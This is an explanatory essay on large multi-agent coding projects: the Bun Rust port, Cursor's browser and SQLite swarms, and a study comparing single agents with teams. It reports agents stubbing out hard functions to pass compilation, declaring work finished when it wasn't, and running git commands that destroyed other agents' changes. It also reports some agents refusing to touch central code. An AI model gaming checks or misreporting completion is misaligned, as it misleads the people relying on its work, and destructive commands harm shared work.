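The procedure was a loop in which one agent translated a file, two others checked the translation for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner started it on all 1,448 files, and about two minutes later the agents were destroying each other's work. They shared a folder, and one of them ran a Git command that sets aside every uncommitted change in it, including other agents' changes. Another ran a command that discards such changes.

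A separate copy of the codebase for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned all Git commands except those that save one specific file. He also banned slow commands, including Rust's compiler. This worked but was too slow, so he split the job among four copies of the codebase, with 16 agents on each.

Sumner gives the breakdown for a later stage, when the 64 agents ran as 16 loops of four. If each loop handled one piece at a time, the agents worked on only 16 pieces at once, and at most two of the four agents in each loop were busy, because reviewers can't start until there is something to review. A single slow text search could also freeze the disk for minutes, making every agent wait.

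The port was still very fast. The project's commit record shows about 758,000 lines added between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on May 4, three quarters of what the port finally added to the codebase. According to Sumner, none of the code worked at that point.

### Assembling the translated files

The rest of the 11 days went mostly into making the files work together. The old code had compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted the new code split into about 100 packages, which Rust calls crates, so that it would compile faster. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, and many of the translated ones did. No agent working on a single file could have solved this. Sumner ran one workflow to decide where to put the code that caused the circular dependencies and another to move it.

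Once the circular dependencies were gone, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The workflow ran the compiler once at the start, grouped the errors by crate and file, and divided them among the agents. Some agents took the goal of getting everything to compile too literally and replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and this stopped within a few hours.

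The next stage was short and left little room for parallel work. Bun crashed on startup, and no test could run until somebody fixed that. Once Bun could run tests, the agents worked through the failing ones, with the test files split by folder among the four copies. Tests that looked independent shared the machine's resources. Some used up all of its network connections, and others started about 10,000 processes or wrote gigabytes to disk. Sumner limited each test's memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

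| Stage | Unit of work | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig file | 2 days |
| Compiler errors | Crate | 12 hours |
| Tests on Sumner's machine | Failing test | 2 days |
| Tests on all platforms | Failing test | 3 days |

These times are Gergely's estimates. The last stage slowed sharply towards its end. In the first two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, or about 475 a day. Getting every test to pass took another day and a half on Linux, and almost a day more on Windows. The last failures were probably harder than the rest, and with 23 files left there were also fewer jobs than agents.

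### Checks, costs and what Sumner leaves out

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port on May 14, after every test had passed on all six platforms. He confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

The reviewing agents were a second check. They saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, much like Devin Review, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught translated code that released memory while another component still needed it, even though the code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner read a lot of the code himself alongside the Zig original, though he can't have read all of the million lines.

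Nineteen known regressions (things that had worked before the port) got through, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. At least one came from a failed handoff between stages. An agent didn't have a number it needed, so it put in 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The original value was 2,048. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

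The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at developer prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed a year. That estimate compares models with people, so it doesn't show how much the parallel agents sped up the work. Measuring the speedup would require the time a single agent takes, which Sumner doesn't report. He also doesn't report the cost of each stage, how he divided the Zig files among the four copies, or the cost of the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review and continuous automated testing.

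Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, adds that Sumner gives no compile times for the new code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he is hardly neutral. His main objection is that the tests had missed a great many bugs in the Zig version, so he argues that they are not a good reason to trust a million lines that no person has reviewed. This objection is weaker for a port, which only has to behave as the old program did, bugs included. The tests are a good check on the behavior they cover. Kelley is right about the behavior they don't cover, and the 19 regressions are examples.

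Use since then has been reassuring. In July, Willison found the Rust version of Bun in his own installation of Claude Code, so it was already running on a very large number of computers. The first stable release followed on August 20. Gergely thinks others could do the same if they have an engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing the outcome.

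### Dividing by test and dividing by file

| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Duration | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Tokens written | 140 million | 690 million |
| Code produced | 100,000 lines | About a million lines |
| First way of dividing the work | By failing test | By existing source file |
| Standard of correctness | Test suites and GCC | Bun's existing tests and Zig code |

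When a port is divided by source file, the full list of tasks is known from the start. Each file is assigned to an agent, which has the old version to copy. But the agents learn very little about whether their work fits together until nearly all of it is written. Sumner's port had hundreds of thousands of lines before any of it ran.

Dividing the work by failing tests lets an agent find out quickly whether its change worked, and the program improves as the team goes along. But someone must already have written the tests, and the number of failures can be far larger or smaller than the number of underlying faults. Sumner could start by dividing the work by file because he already had the files. Once the agents had translated them, he too divided the work by errors and failing tests.

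The projects also differed in who made the shared decisions. In the Bun port, Sumner made as many as he could before the translation began, and each file had one writer at a time. This is close to the weaker form of the single-writer rule that Cognition's managed Devins follow. Carlini specified a few points of design and left the rest to whichever agent reached them first. Near the end of his project, new features kept breaking old ones. He added automatic checks on every change, which helped, but the agents still couldn't make much more progress. The lack of an orchestrator may not explain this, since Sumner also had a newer model and a design that people had been working on for five years.

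## Cursor's browser and SQLite projects

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run far more agents on one codebase than Carlini or Sumner did, and it has described the designs that failed as well as the one it kept. Its first large project was a web browser, which Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began as a side project in November 2025. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were working on it. In July 2026, Cursor had agents build a copy of the database SQLite to compare an old version of its system with a new one. Lin wrote the company's reports on both projects.

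### Equal agents and a locked file

Lin first asked a single agent to plan a browser engine, then kept telling it to continue. He reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the whole, got stuck on details and announced success far too early. He then had the agent work out which parts of the browser depended on which, and manually started agents on the parts that could go ahead. This got more done, but the results were hardly better because the agents could not communicate with each other or report problems with the project as a whole.

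In the first automated version, Lin gave all the agents the same role. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, picked a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file while it did this, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three would have, and spent most of their time waiting.

Some arithmetic shows how a lock can do this. Suppose an agent holds the lock for *h* minutes of every job and works for another *w* minutes without it. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the team can complete at most one job every *h* minutes, and

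speedup ≤ (*h* + *w*) / *h*

If a job takes 20 minutes and the agent needs the lock for one of them, up to 20 agents can work without getting in each other's way. If it keeps the lock for 10 minutes, there is room for two, and the other eighteen add nothing. A speedup of three or less would mean that agents held the lock for at least a third of their working time. Cursor's agents did hold on to it for too long, and sometimes forgot to release it at all. (Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, so an agent that kept one blocked only that task.)

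The locks were also unreliable. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's first post on the project, Lin mentions agents that failed while holding a lock, tried to take one they already had, or changed the file without locking it. He replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, a database method in which any agent can read the file at any time, but a change fails if another agent has altered the file since the first last read it. This was simpler and sturdier, but it didn't fix the deeper problem that agents with equal status avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. As a result, no agent took on long tasks that spanned several parts of the browser.

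### Rounds, and an executor with too much to do

Lin then divided the roles. A planner wrote out the whole approach, and an executor was responsible for carrying it out and gave tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. An agent was now responsible for the hard problems, and each worker could concentrate on one task.

But each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, as in Anthropic's batches. And because everything was planned beforehand, an agent heading in the wrong direction couldn't correct itself until the next round.

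So Lin dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan as it worked. It could start a new task without waiting for the other workers, and revise its plan when something unexpected happened. This removed the rounds, and Lin found that the judge was unnecessary too.

The executor now went to sleep at random, stopped starting agents, wrote code itself, failed to merge the workers' changes properly, and declared the job finished when it wasn't. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs: planning, exploring the code, researching, starting tasks, checking on workers, reviewing, editing, merging, and deciding whether the work was done.

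### Planners that start other planners

In the design Lin kept, a root planner is responsible for the entire request but writes no code. It studies the state of the project and creates tasks. If part of the job is large enough to need its own plan, the planner starts a sub-planner, which handles that part and can start further sub-planners. Codex forbids this recursion by default, but Cursor depends on it because a single planner in charge of a whole browser has too much to handle and develops what Lin calls tunnel vision.

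Each worker takes a task and works in its own copy of the codebase. It has no information about the larger system and doesn't communicate with other agents. When it finishes, the system sends its handoff to the planner that requested the work. The handoff covers what the worker did, its concerns, any departures from its instructions, and what it found along the way.

A planner receives each handoff as a new message, even if it had considered its part finished. Suppose a worker laying out tables reports that some font measurements are wrong. Its planner can immediately create a task to fix them, or pass the report up if another planner is responsible for the fonts. Planners can therefore change their plans while other workers are still busy, which was impossible with rounds. However, information from one branch of the tree reaches another only through a planner above both.

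The instructions also mattered a great deal. A planner produced only a few tasks when told to generate "many tasks", but made much more ambitious plans when told to generate 20 to 100.

*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview published in January, shows one of these trees working on CSS, the language that describes how a web page should look. After nearly 46 hours, the tree had 9 planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished, with no task waiting for a worker. The display also seems to show about 13.4 billion tokens, or nearly 40 million for each task finished or in progress.

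### One gate for hundreds of workers

Cursor originally sent all the workers' changes through one agent, the integrator. It was meant to control quality with the whole project in view and to stop hundreds of workers from trying to merge at once, but it became a bottleneck. At the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each one, hardly enough to read a change, let alone judge it. Adding workers would only have made the queue longer. Lin removed the integrator and let workers push their own changes.

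At first, Cursor also required the code to be completely correct before every commit, which had a similar effect. With hundreds of agents, a single typing error or changed function name could stop all work. Workers left their own tasks to repair it, and many of them tried to fix the same error and interfered with each other's changes.

Suppose that one commit in a hundred contains an error, and that everyone has to stop for six minutes while somebody fixes it. A team that would otherwise make 1,000 commits an hour makes a hundred in six minutes, then waits for six, so it manages 500 an hour. With ten times as many agents, the team makes its hundred commits in 36 seconds but still waits six minutes, so it manages about 909 an hour. That is less than double the output, and no number of agents could take it past 1,000 an hour.

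Lin therefore let the agents commit code with small errors, expecting another agent to fix them soon. He says the number of errors stayed small and steady. But the code may rarely have been error-free, so he suggests a separate branch where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and repairs it before release. The final repair is still serial, but the other agents no longer have to wait for it.

The agents also had to share hardware. When hundreds of them compiled the same large program at once, they read and wrote many gigabytes a second, and the disk became the bottleneck. A later run split the program into many crates, and the agents spent far less time waiting for the compiler. Lin reports several times the earlier throughput.

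### What the browser could do

The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of Rust in about 1,000 files. At the peak, 2,000 agents worked in several trees, each with about 300 agents on its own machine. By late January the project, FastRender, had nearly 30,000 commits. Even if all were made in that week, the average was under 180 an hour, well below the peak hourly rate.

Most of those commits caused no merge conflicts, which Lin attributes to how well the planners divided the work. Browser work is easier to divide because style rules, scripts and page structure have separate written standards, and the agents had copies of these in the codebase.

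*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that the browser "kind of works". His post about it got more than six million views, and other programmers soon tried to build the browser for themselves.

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 compiler errors and found no commit among the latest hundred that compiled cleanly. Cursor had published no build instructions and hadn't said which version produced its screenshots. The blogger concedes that Cursor never explicitly claimed the browser worked, but argues that its wording gave that impression.

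On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Wilson Lin replied that the system sometimes left the code in an incomplete state but did converge, and that he had now added a newer version which fixed the builds. This fits his decision to tolerate errors. A hundred commits is also a short part of such a project, about six minutes at the peak rate. But the objection was fair, because a reader who downloads a program that won't compile can't tell whether the error is temporary or permanent. Cursor had skipped the repaired snapshot that is part of its own method. Readers also asked Lin what he had done to get the code to compile, which bears on Cursor's claim that the agents needed no human help.

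The browser did run within days. Willison (2026) followed the new instructions and opened Google's home page and his own site, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note with the same title as Cursor's post. Both pages were legible and mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign beside the search button. He was very impressed, as he had predicted that AI would do this by 2029. In his later interview, the browser also loaded Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly and without JavaScript. One of the agents had switched JavaScript off while others were still writing that part.

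### How much of it was from scratch

Truell had called the rendering engine "from-scratch" and listed HTML parsing and a custom JavaScript machine among its parts. The Hacker News user nindalf found that the project used the libraries html5ever, cssparser and rquickjs. The first two come from Servo, an existing browser engine in Rust, and the third runs JavaScript. nindalf concluded that the agents had only called code that people had written.

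This was exaggerated. Another reader pointed out that Servo's code handled only certain jobs, such as splitting HTML into its basic pieces, and that the agents had written most of the layout engine. Lin also denied that the agents had just combined existing libraries, and said they had written the code for the page structure, the style rules, several kinds of layout and the drawing of the page. But he agreed that they should have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and he began to remove those parts. He proposed counting a browser as built from scratch if it uses only libraries that other major browsers also use. Taffy, which calculates two common types of page layout, would fail that test. He blamed his instructions, which hadn't said what the agents could borrow. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries.

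One of the borrowed libraries is interesting for another reason. Lin recalls that an agent brought in QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because it needed one for its own task and knew that other agents were still writing theirs. It meant the library to be temporary. Programmers do this all the time, and it turns a serial pair of tasks into a parallel one, provided that the stand-in behaves enough like the real part and that somebody remembers to replace it. (In the Bun port, nobody replaced the number 64.)

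A basic browser may not have needed thousands of agents. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity that they built a browser with a single Codex agent. The work took three days, and the browser had 20,000 lines of Rust and used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. FastRender had grown to around 1.6 million lines, about 80 times as many. Willison called the small browser a very solid basic renderer. The comparison is loose because FastRender attempted much more. A skilled person also steered the single agent throughout, while nobody could steer Cursor's agents during a run. Still, the single agent's browser could display ordinary web pages, which was much of what impressed people about FastRender.

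### SQLite from the manual alone

The SQLite experiment has a better measure of success than screenshots. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor gave its agents the 835-page SQLite manual and asked them to implement all of it in Rust. The agents had no access to the internet, SQLite's source code, its tests or a working copy of SQLite.

Cursor graded each new database by the share of queries it answered correctly in sqllogictest, which contains millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know this test existed, so they couldn't write code just to pass it, as Lattner suspected Carlini's agents of doing. After each run Cursor also checked the code for shortcuts. SQLite's source code is public and widely copied, so it was very probably in the models' training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents can build a database from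 a description alone. This matters less for comparing the two systems, because both used the same models.

The old and new systems each did the task with four combinations of models. In two of these, a single model, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, was both planner and worker. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 was the planner, and the workers ran on Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model.

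| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Score at four hours, all combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Final score, Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 97% | 100% |
| Final score, Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Engine code, Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013 lines | 4,645 lines |
| Engine code, Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 lines | 9,908 lines |

The new system did better with every combination of models, and all four of its databases eventually passed the entire test. The choice of models also mattered, since the best old run was ahead of the worst new one at four hours. Given more time, the old system also passed the entire test at least once, but it needed six and a half times as much code.

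Lin warns against reading much into the exact score at a given hour. Some runs built broad foundations first and scored badly for hours before a sudden rise, while others went deep into one area and levelled off early. He seems to have run each combination once, so part of the difference between combinations may be luck. He had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it went into runaway spirals under instructions that the other models handled well, so the system evidently needs some tuning for each model.

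A database can get a perfect score on sqllogictest and still be unable to replace SQLite, because the test compares answers to queries and reveals little about what happens when the power fails or two programs write to the same database. Cursor published the code from a further run that used only Opus 4.8. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) finds that this version has no command-line tool, no interface for C programs and no locks to protect a database from a second program.

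### What 68,000 commits achieved

The Grok 4.5 runs differed most. The old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace, but it was getting out of control, and Cursor paused it before the end of the second hour. The new system reached 80% in four hours.

By then the old run had accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, or more than one per commit, and the rate was still rising. In a single file, 1,173 agents had caused 7,771 conflicts. Many of the commits must have altered other agents' work. For example, if one agent adds a function, another overwrites it and a third restores it, the project gains three commits but only one function.

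The new run had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in its four hours, and at most 47 in any one file. It also made far fewer commits, about 1,900 if it kept up its early pace, so there may still have been a conflict for every two commits. Much of the new system's success probably came from doing less unnecessary work, and only part from merging more cleanly.

For the new system, Lin's team wrote a replacement for Git that can handle about 1,000 commits a second at its peak, though even the old Grok run made only nine or ten a second. The replacement is still useful because every change passes through it, so the system can detect collisions there and act on them.

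### When two planners decide the same question

The conflict counts measure clashes in the text of the code. Some of the worst failures began earlier, when planners made inconsistent decisions. Lin describes two versions of this problem, with different remedies.

In what he calls split-brain design, two planners working without information about each other build the same thing in different parts of the codebase. Git reports no conflict because they never touch the same file. The old Grok run ended up with 54 crates (packages), including three separate ones for SQL. To prevent this, Cursor instructed planners to make the design decisions themselves before delegating and to make sure that no two branches below them decide the same question. The new run settled on nine crates early and never added another.

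This applies the weaker single-writer rule from the managed Devins at every level of the tree. If two branches both need to know how the database stores a date, the planner above them has to decide that first. Everything below that decision waits for it, which adds a little serial depth at each level but avoids a great deal of repair.

In the second case, the planners know about each other and disagree. Each changes the same files back to suit its own plan, and a better merging tool doesn't help because both versions may be good code. Cursor now has agents write their decisions in shared design documents, and code that relies on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to its document. If two planners have contradicted each other, an agent called a reconciler merges the documents, and the references carry the result to the dependent code. Presumably the compiler then reports every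 reference to a decision that no longer exists, so planners don't have to keep track of which code relied on it.

In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts between their changes themselves. By July he thought they were bad at it, because a worker has to stop and absorb the other agent's context, and in practice it either overwrites the other agent's change or gives up its own. Cursor now uses a neutral agent to resolve each conflict on behalf of both sides. This agent resembles the abandoned integrator, but it only has to look at conflicting changes, and all others bypass it.

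Oversized files caused many of the collisions. Each agent adds a few lines to a popular file, and none is responsible for its length. If 20 agents are editing one file, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of agents whose changes might clash. Splitting the file into ten, with two agents in each, reduces that to 10 pairs. Workers can now flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new commits to it while another agent divides it into smaller modules. Afterwards, more agents can work on its contents at the same time.

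Some agents had the opposite fault and refused to change central code even when it was wrong. Lin thinks models learned this habit from working on people's codebases. Cursor let them break things on purpose. An agent can make a small change outside its own task and leave a comment explaining why. Any code that depended on the old version then fails to compile, and whichever agent encounters the error reads the comment and adapts its own part. This could not have worked under the rule that every commit must be free of errors.

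Cursor also added reviewers that see different things. One might get the worker's whole transcript, another only its output, and a third just the codebase. Lin found that no single view caught everything, but several together did much better. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of the bugs will together miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same bugs.

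Finally, the agents keep a Field Guide, a folder of notes on things that surprised them. Every new agent receives the folder's index at the start, and the number of lines is limited. The guide is meant to reduce repeated exploration, and Lin calls the early results promising.

The experiment compared a system with all these remedies to one without them. It is good evidence that the combination works, but it can't show how much each remedy contributed, and some may have done very little.

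### Strong planners and cheap workers

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the costs for all the combinations, some of which appear only in Cursor's charts.

| Models in the new system | Cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 as planner, Composer 2.5 as worker | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 in both roles | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 as planner, Composer 2.5 as worker | $2,234 |
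| Opus 4.8 on its own | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 on its own | $20,057 |

"On its own" probably means that the same model did both the planning and the work. If so, replacing Opus workers with Composer saved about three quarters of the cost, and replacing Fable workers saved nearly nine tenths. Cursor graded the Opus-only and Fable-only runs only informally, so the exact benefit of the extra spending is unknown, but the cheaper combinations already scored 100%.

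The saving is possible because workers use most of the tokens, at least 69% in every run and over 90% in most. In the cheapest run, the planner accounted for a small fraction of the tokens but about two thirds of the bill. Lin argues that only a few steps in a large task need a top model, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. Once a planner has turned those into explicit instructions, a cheaper model can follow them.

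Cursor contrasts the $9,373 cost of the GPT-5.5 workers with the $411 cost of the Composer workers under Opus. According to The Decoder, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in all, and the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion. If workers had about the same share of the tokens in both runs, the GPT-5.5 workers used nearly six times as many tokens as the Composer workers, at about four times the price per token. This suggests that the number of tokens mattered at least as much as the price, though The Decoder attributes the difference in cost almost entirely to price.

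The two runs with Composer workers show the same thing. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens for planning that its planning bill was slightly smaller. Its workers then used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, and the whole run cost two thirds more. Fable's shorter plans may have left more for the workers to figure out, or its design may simply have needed more code, as the line counts suggest. With only one run of each, the difference could also be chance. The planner with the smallest bill isn't necessarily the cheapest overall, because the quality of a plan affects the cost of carrying it out.

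Cursor has a financial interest in these results. It sells Composer, which Truell says is based on Kimi K2.5. SpaceX has bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, so Lin also calls Grok 4.5 "our" model.

### Small contexts or parallel work

Lin suspects that his system benefits more from keeping each agent's context small than from parallelism. A single agent that builds a database has to keep track of the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current function all at once. It can concentrate on the function and neglect the goal, or the other way round. In Cursor's tree, planners never write code, so low-level detail never fills their context windows, and workers never plan.

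Suppose a job has 100 pieces, and each takes 50,000 tokens of reading, trial and error, and writing. A single agent has to take in five million tokens, far more than its context window holds, so it must keep summarising or deleting what it has learned. A planner that receives a 500-token handoff for each piece reads only 50,000 tokens. If ten sub-planners manage ten pieces each, each sub-planner reads 5,000 tokens, and so does the root planner if the sub-planners' reports are also 500 tokens long. The planners would read just as little if the workers ran one after another.

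The idea is plausible, and Moonshot's single agent came close to the swarm on BrowseComp once its old history was being deleted. Cursor has also built the same separation into a product. *Introducing Projects*, by Robbins and Lindh, describes a coordinator that directs thousands of subagents and writes no code itself. They report that people who mainly use the product merge six times as many pull requests, but they may well have been the busiest programmers to begin with.

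However, the SQLite experiment doesn't support the idea much. The old system already separated planners from workers, so its agents had small contexts too, and it still collapsed with Grok 4.5. Small contexts also caused some of the trouble, because two planners build the same thing twice when neither can see what the other has decided. Many of the remedies, including the design documents and the Field Guide, put selected information back into contexts that had become too narrow.

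To separate the two explanations, Cursor would have to run the tree without the parallelism. Three runs would be enough, with the same model throughout and the same total number of tokens:

| Run | Context | Agents working at once |
|---|---|---|
| A | One long context, summarised when it fills up | 1 |
| B | Separate contexts for planners and workers | 1 |
| C | Separate contexts for planners and workers | Hundreds |

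Each run should be graded when its tokens run out, not after four hours, because a time limit would favour the parallel run regardless of why it succeeded. If B did much better than A, small contexts would have improved the work. Comparing B with C would then show what parallelism adds, which might be only speed. C could even score lower than B, because agents that take turns can always read what the last one wrote and never have to merge anything.

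Run B would be slow. If a hundred workers are busy for four hours in run C, doing the same work one agent at a time would take up to 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. But Lin believes dividing the context also helps on moderately sized tasks, so Cursor could try it on something much smaller than a database.

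## Controlled comparisons of one agent with many

Cursor, Anthropic and Moonshot haven't published a test that gives one agent and many agents the same job and the same number of tokens, but other researchers have tried this on smaller jobs. In the largest attempt, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

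The study has grown since its first version. In January 2026, Kim and Liu (2026) described on Google Research's blog the results from 180 configurations, each consisting of one model working in one design on one benchmark. The earlier abstract lists four benchmarks, for financial analysis, web browsing, planning and office work. The latest version has 260 configurations and adds two benchmarks, for repairing software and for working at a command line. The journal version has a more modest title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), and its abstract describes the main finding as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

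### Five designs

| Design | How it works | Average turns per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent works alone | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Three agents work and discuss the task over three rounds | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 46.3% |
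| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs subagents that also exchange some messages directly | 44.3 | 45.2% |

Only the centralised design closely resembles the systems that Anthropic and Moonshot sell. In the decentralised design, the agents hold a discussion. In the independent design, they work in parallel as they would for a vote, but no vote is taken. Kim and colleagues left it out deliberately, to see what parallel work achieves when nobody checks it.

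All five designs used the same tools and task prompts. The researchers also say they matched computation by giving a single agent more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every design.

Other numbers in the paper are hard to reconcile with matched token budgets. The settings allow a single agent 10 iterations, while three subagents with 3 iterations in each of 5 rounds can take 45. The centralised team took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent. The two had almost the same success rate, but the team achieved less than a third as much success per thousand tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the researchers matched only one kind of token, or an upper limit. *PACE*, an audit of nine such comparisons by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), classes the budgets as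 only approximately matched.

*PACE* has a useful rule for comparisons with uneven budgets. A team's win counts only if the single agent had at least as many resources, while its failure to win counts whenever the single agent had no more than the team. If the teams in Kim's study used more resources than the single agents, their losses are convincing, but their wins may be partly due to the extra resources.

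### Results by task

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change | Range for all four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% | −11% to +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% | −15% to −2% |
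| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% | −19% to +2% |
| PlanCraft (planning) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% | −70% to −39% |

Results on the two benchmarks that Kim and colleagues added later are the least reliable, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, compared with 50 or 100 on the other benchmarks. With 20 tasks, a typical score could be off by 20 points in either direction.

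The financial questions divide naturally. A single agent asked about a merger searched the news, opened the company's official filings and ran out of turns before it had looked widely enough. In the centralised team, one subagent read the news and regulatory reports, another read the filings, and a third studied the effect on operations, none needing another's findings. Even the independent team improved on the single agent by 57%, so much of the centralised team's gain probably came from covering more sources, and the rest from the orchestrator.

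### Crafting a wall

PlanCraft is set in the game Minecraft, where players make objects by arranging materials in a crafting grid. In one task, the agent must make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone. An agent that already has the stone needs three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks into the grid in two rows of three, and craft the wall.

The dependence is clearer in a slightly longer version where the agent starts with only cobblestone and quartz. In Minecraft, two of each make two blocks of diorite, so the agent has to make three batches of diorite first.

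| Step | Action | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrange two cobblestones and two quartz in the grid | A grid set up for diorite |
| 2 | Craft | Two diorite and an empty grid |
| 3–6 | Repeat both steps twice | Six diorite and an empty grid |
| 7 | Arrange the six diorite in two rows of three | A grid set up for a wall |
| 8 | Craft | The wall |

Step 8 fails unless step 7 has left the right pattern in the grid, and step 7 can't start until there are six blocks. The three batches of diorite don't need each other's results, but they all need the same grid. If one agent put quartz in it while another was arranging diorite, both recipes would be ruined. The total work and the serial depth are therefore both eight steps, so extra agents can't save any time.

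This explains why a team can't be faster, but not why it scored only half as well. In the three-turn version, the orchestrator told one subagent to research the recipe, which takes a single look-up, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third subagent's job, the crafting, was necessary. Kim and colleagues think the messages about these tasks used up tokens the agents needed for reasoning.

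These teams also had three subagents whatever the task, whereas Anthropic's and Moonshot's orchestrators can leave a simple task to one agent. The 50% loss measures how much performance drops when a system divides a task that should have stayed whole. A system that can tell which tasks not to divide would avoid most of that loss.

### Errors that pass between agents

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks.

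The paper uses two measures. The first, which yields 17.2, estimates from each run's token records how much extra work coordination failures cause. The second is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The average scores give a ratio of 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 for independent agents and 53.7 / 53.4 = 1.01 for the centralised team. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3.

The difference between the designs still makes sense. An aggregator that joins three reports without comparing them passes on their mistakes, while an orchestrator that reads them can notice that two dates conflict or that a company is missing. Single agents left out something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. But orchestration adds other failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These affected 1.8% of centralised runs and 12.4%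 of hybrid runs, which had the most complicated rules about which agents communicate with each other.

The amplification figure didn't by itself predict performance once the researchers accounted for the other properties of each design, so the 17.2 is a poor guide to how much worse the answers will be.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is the rule of thumb that adding agents is unlikely to help if a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks.

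The number comes from a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations. Let *b* be the single agent's score on a benchmark, measured in standard deviations above the average. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *b*

This is positive when *b* is small and negative when it is large. It reaches zero at *b* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45%. A plausible explanation is that a team has less to gain when the single agent seldom fails, but still has the overhead of coordination.

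The threshold's exact value is less certain. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is also uncertain, because the configurations come from only six benchmarks, and when the researchers allow for this, the term is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). They call the threshold their most robust finding because another term, for the single agent's score alone, remains significant. But that term mostly reflects that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

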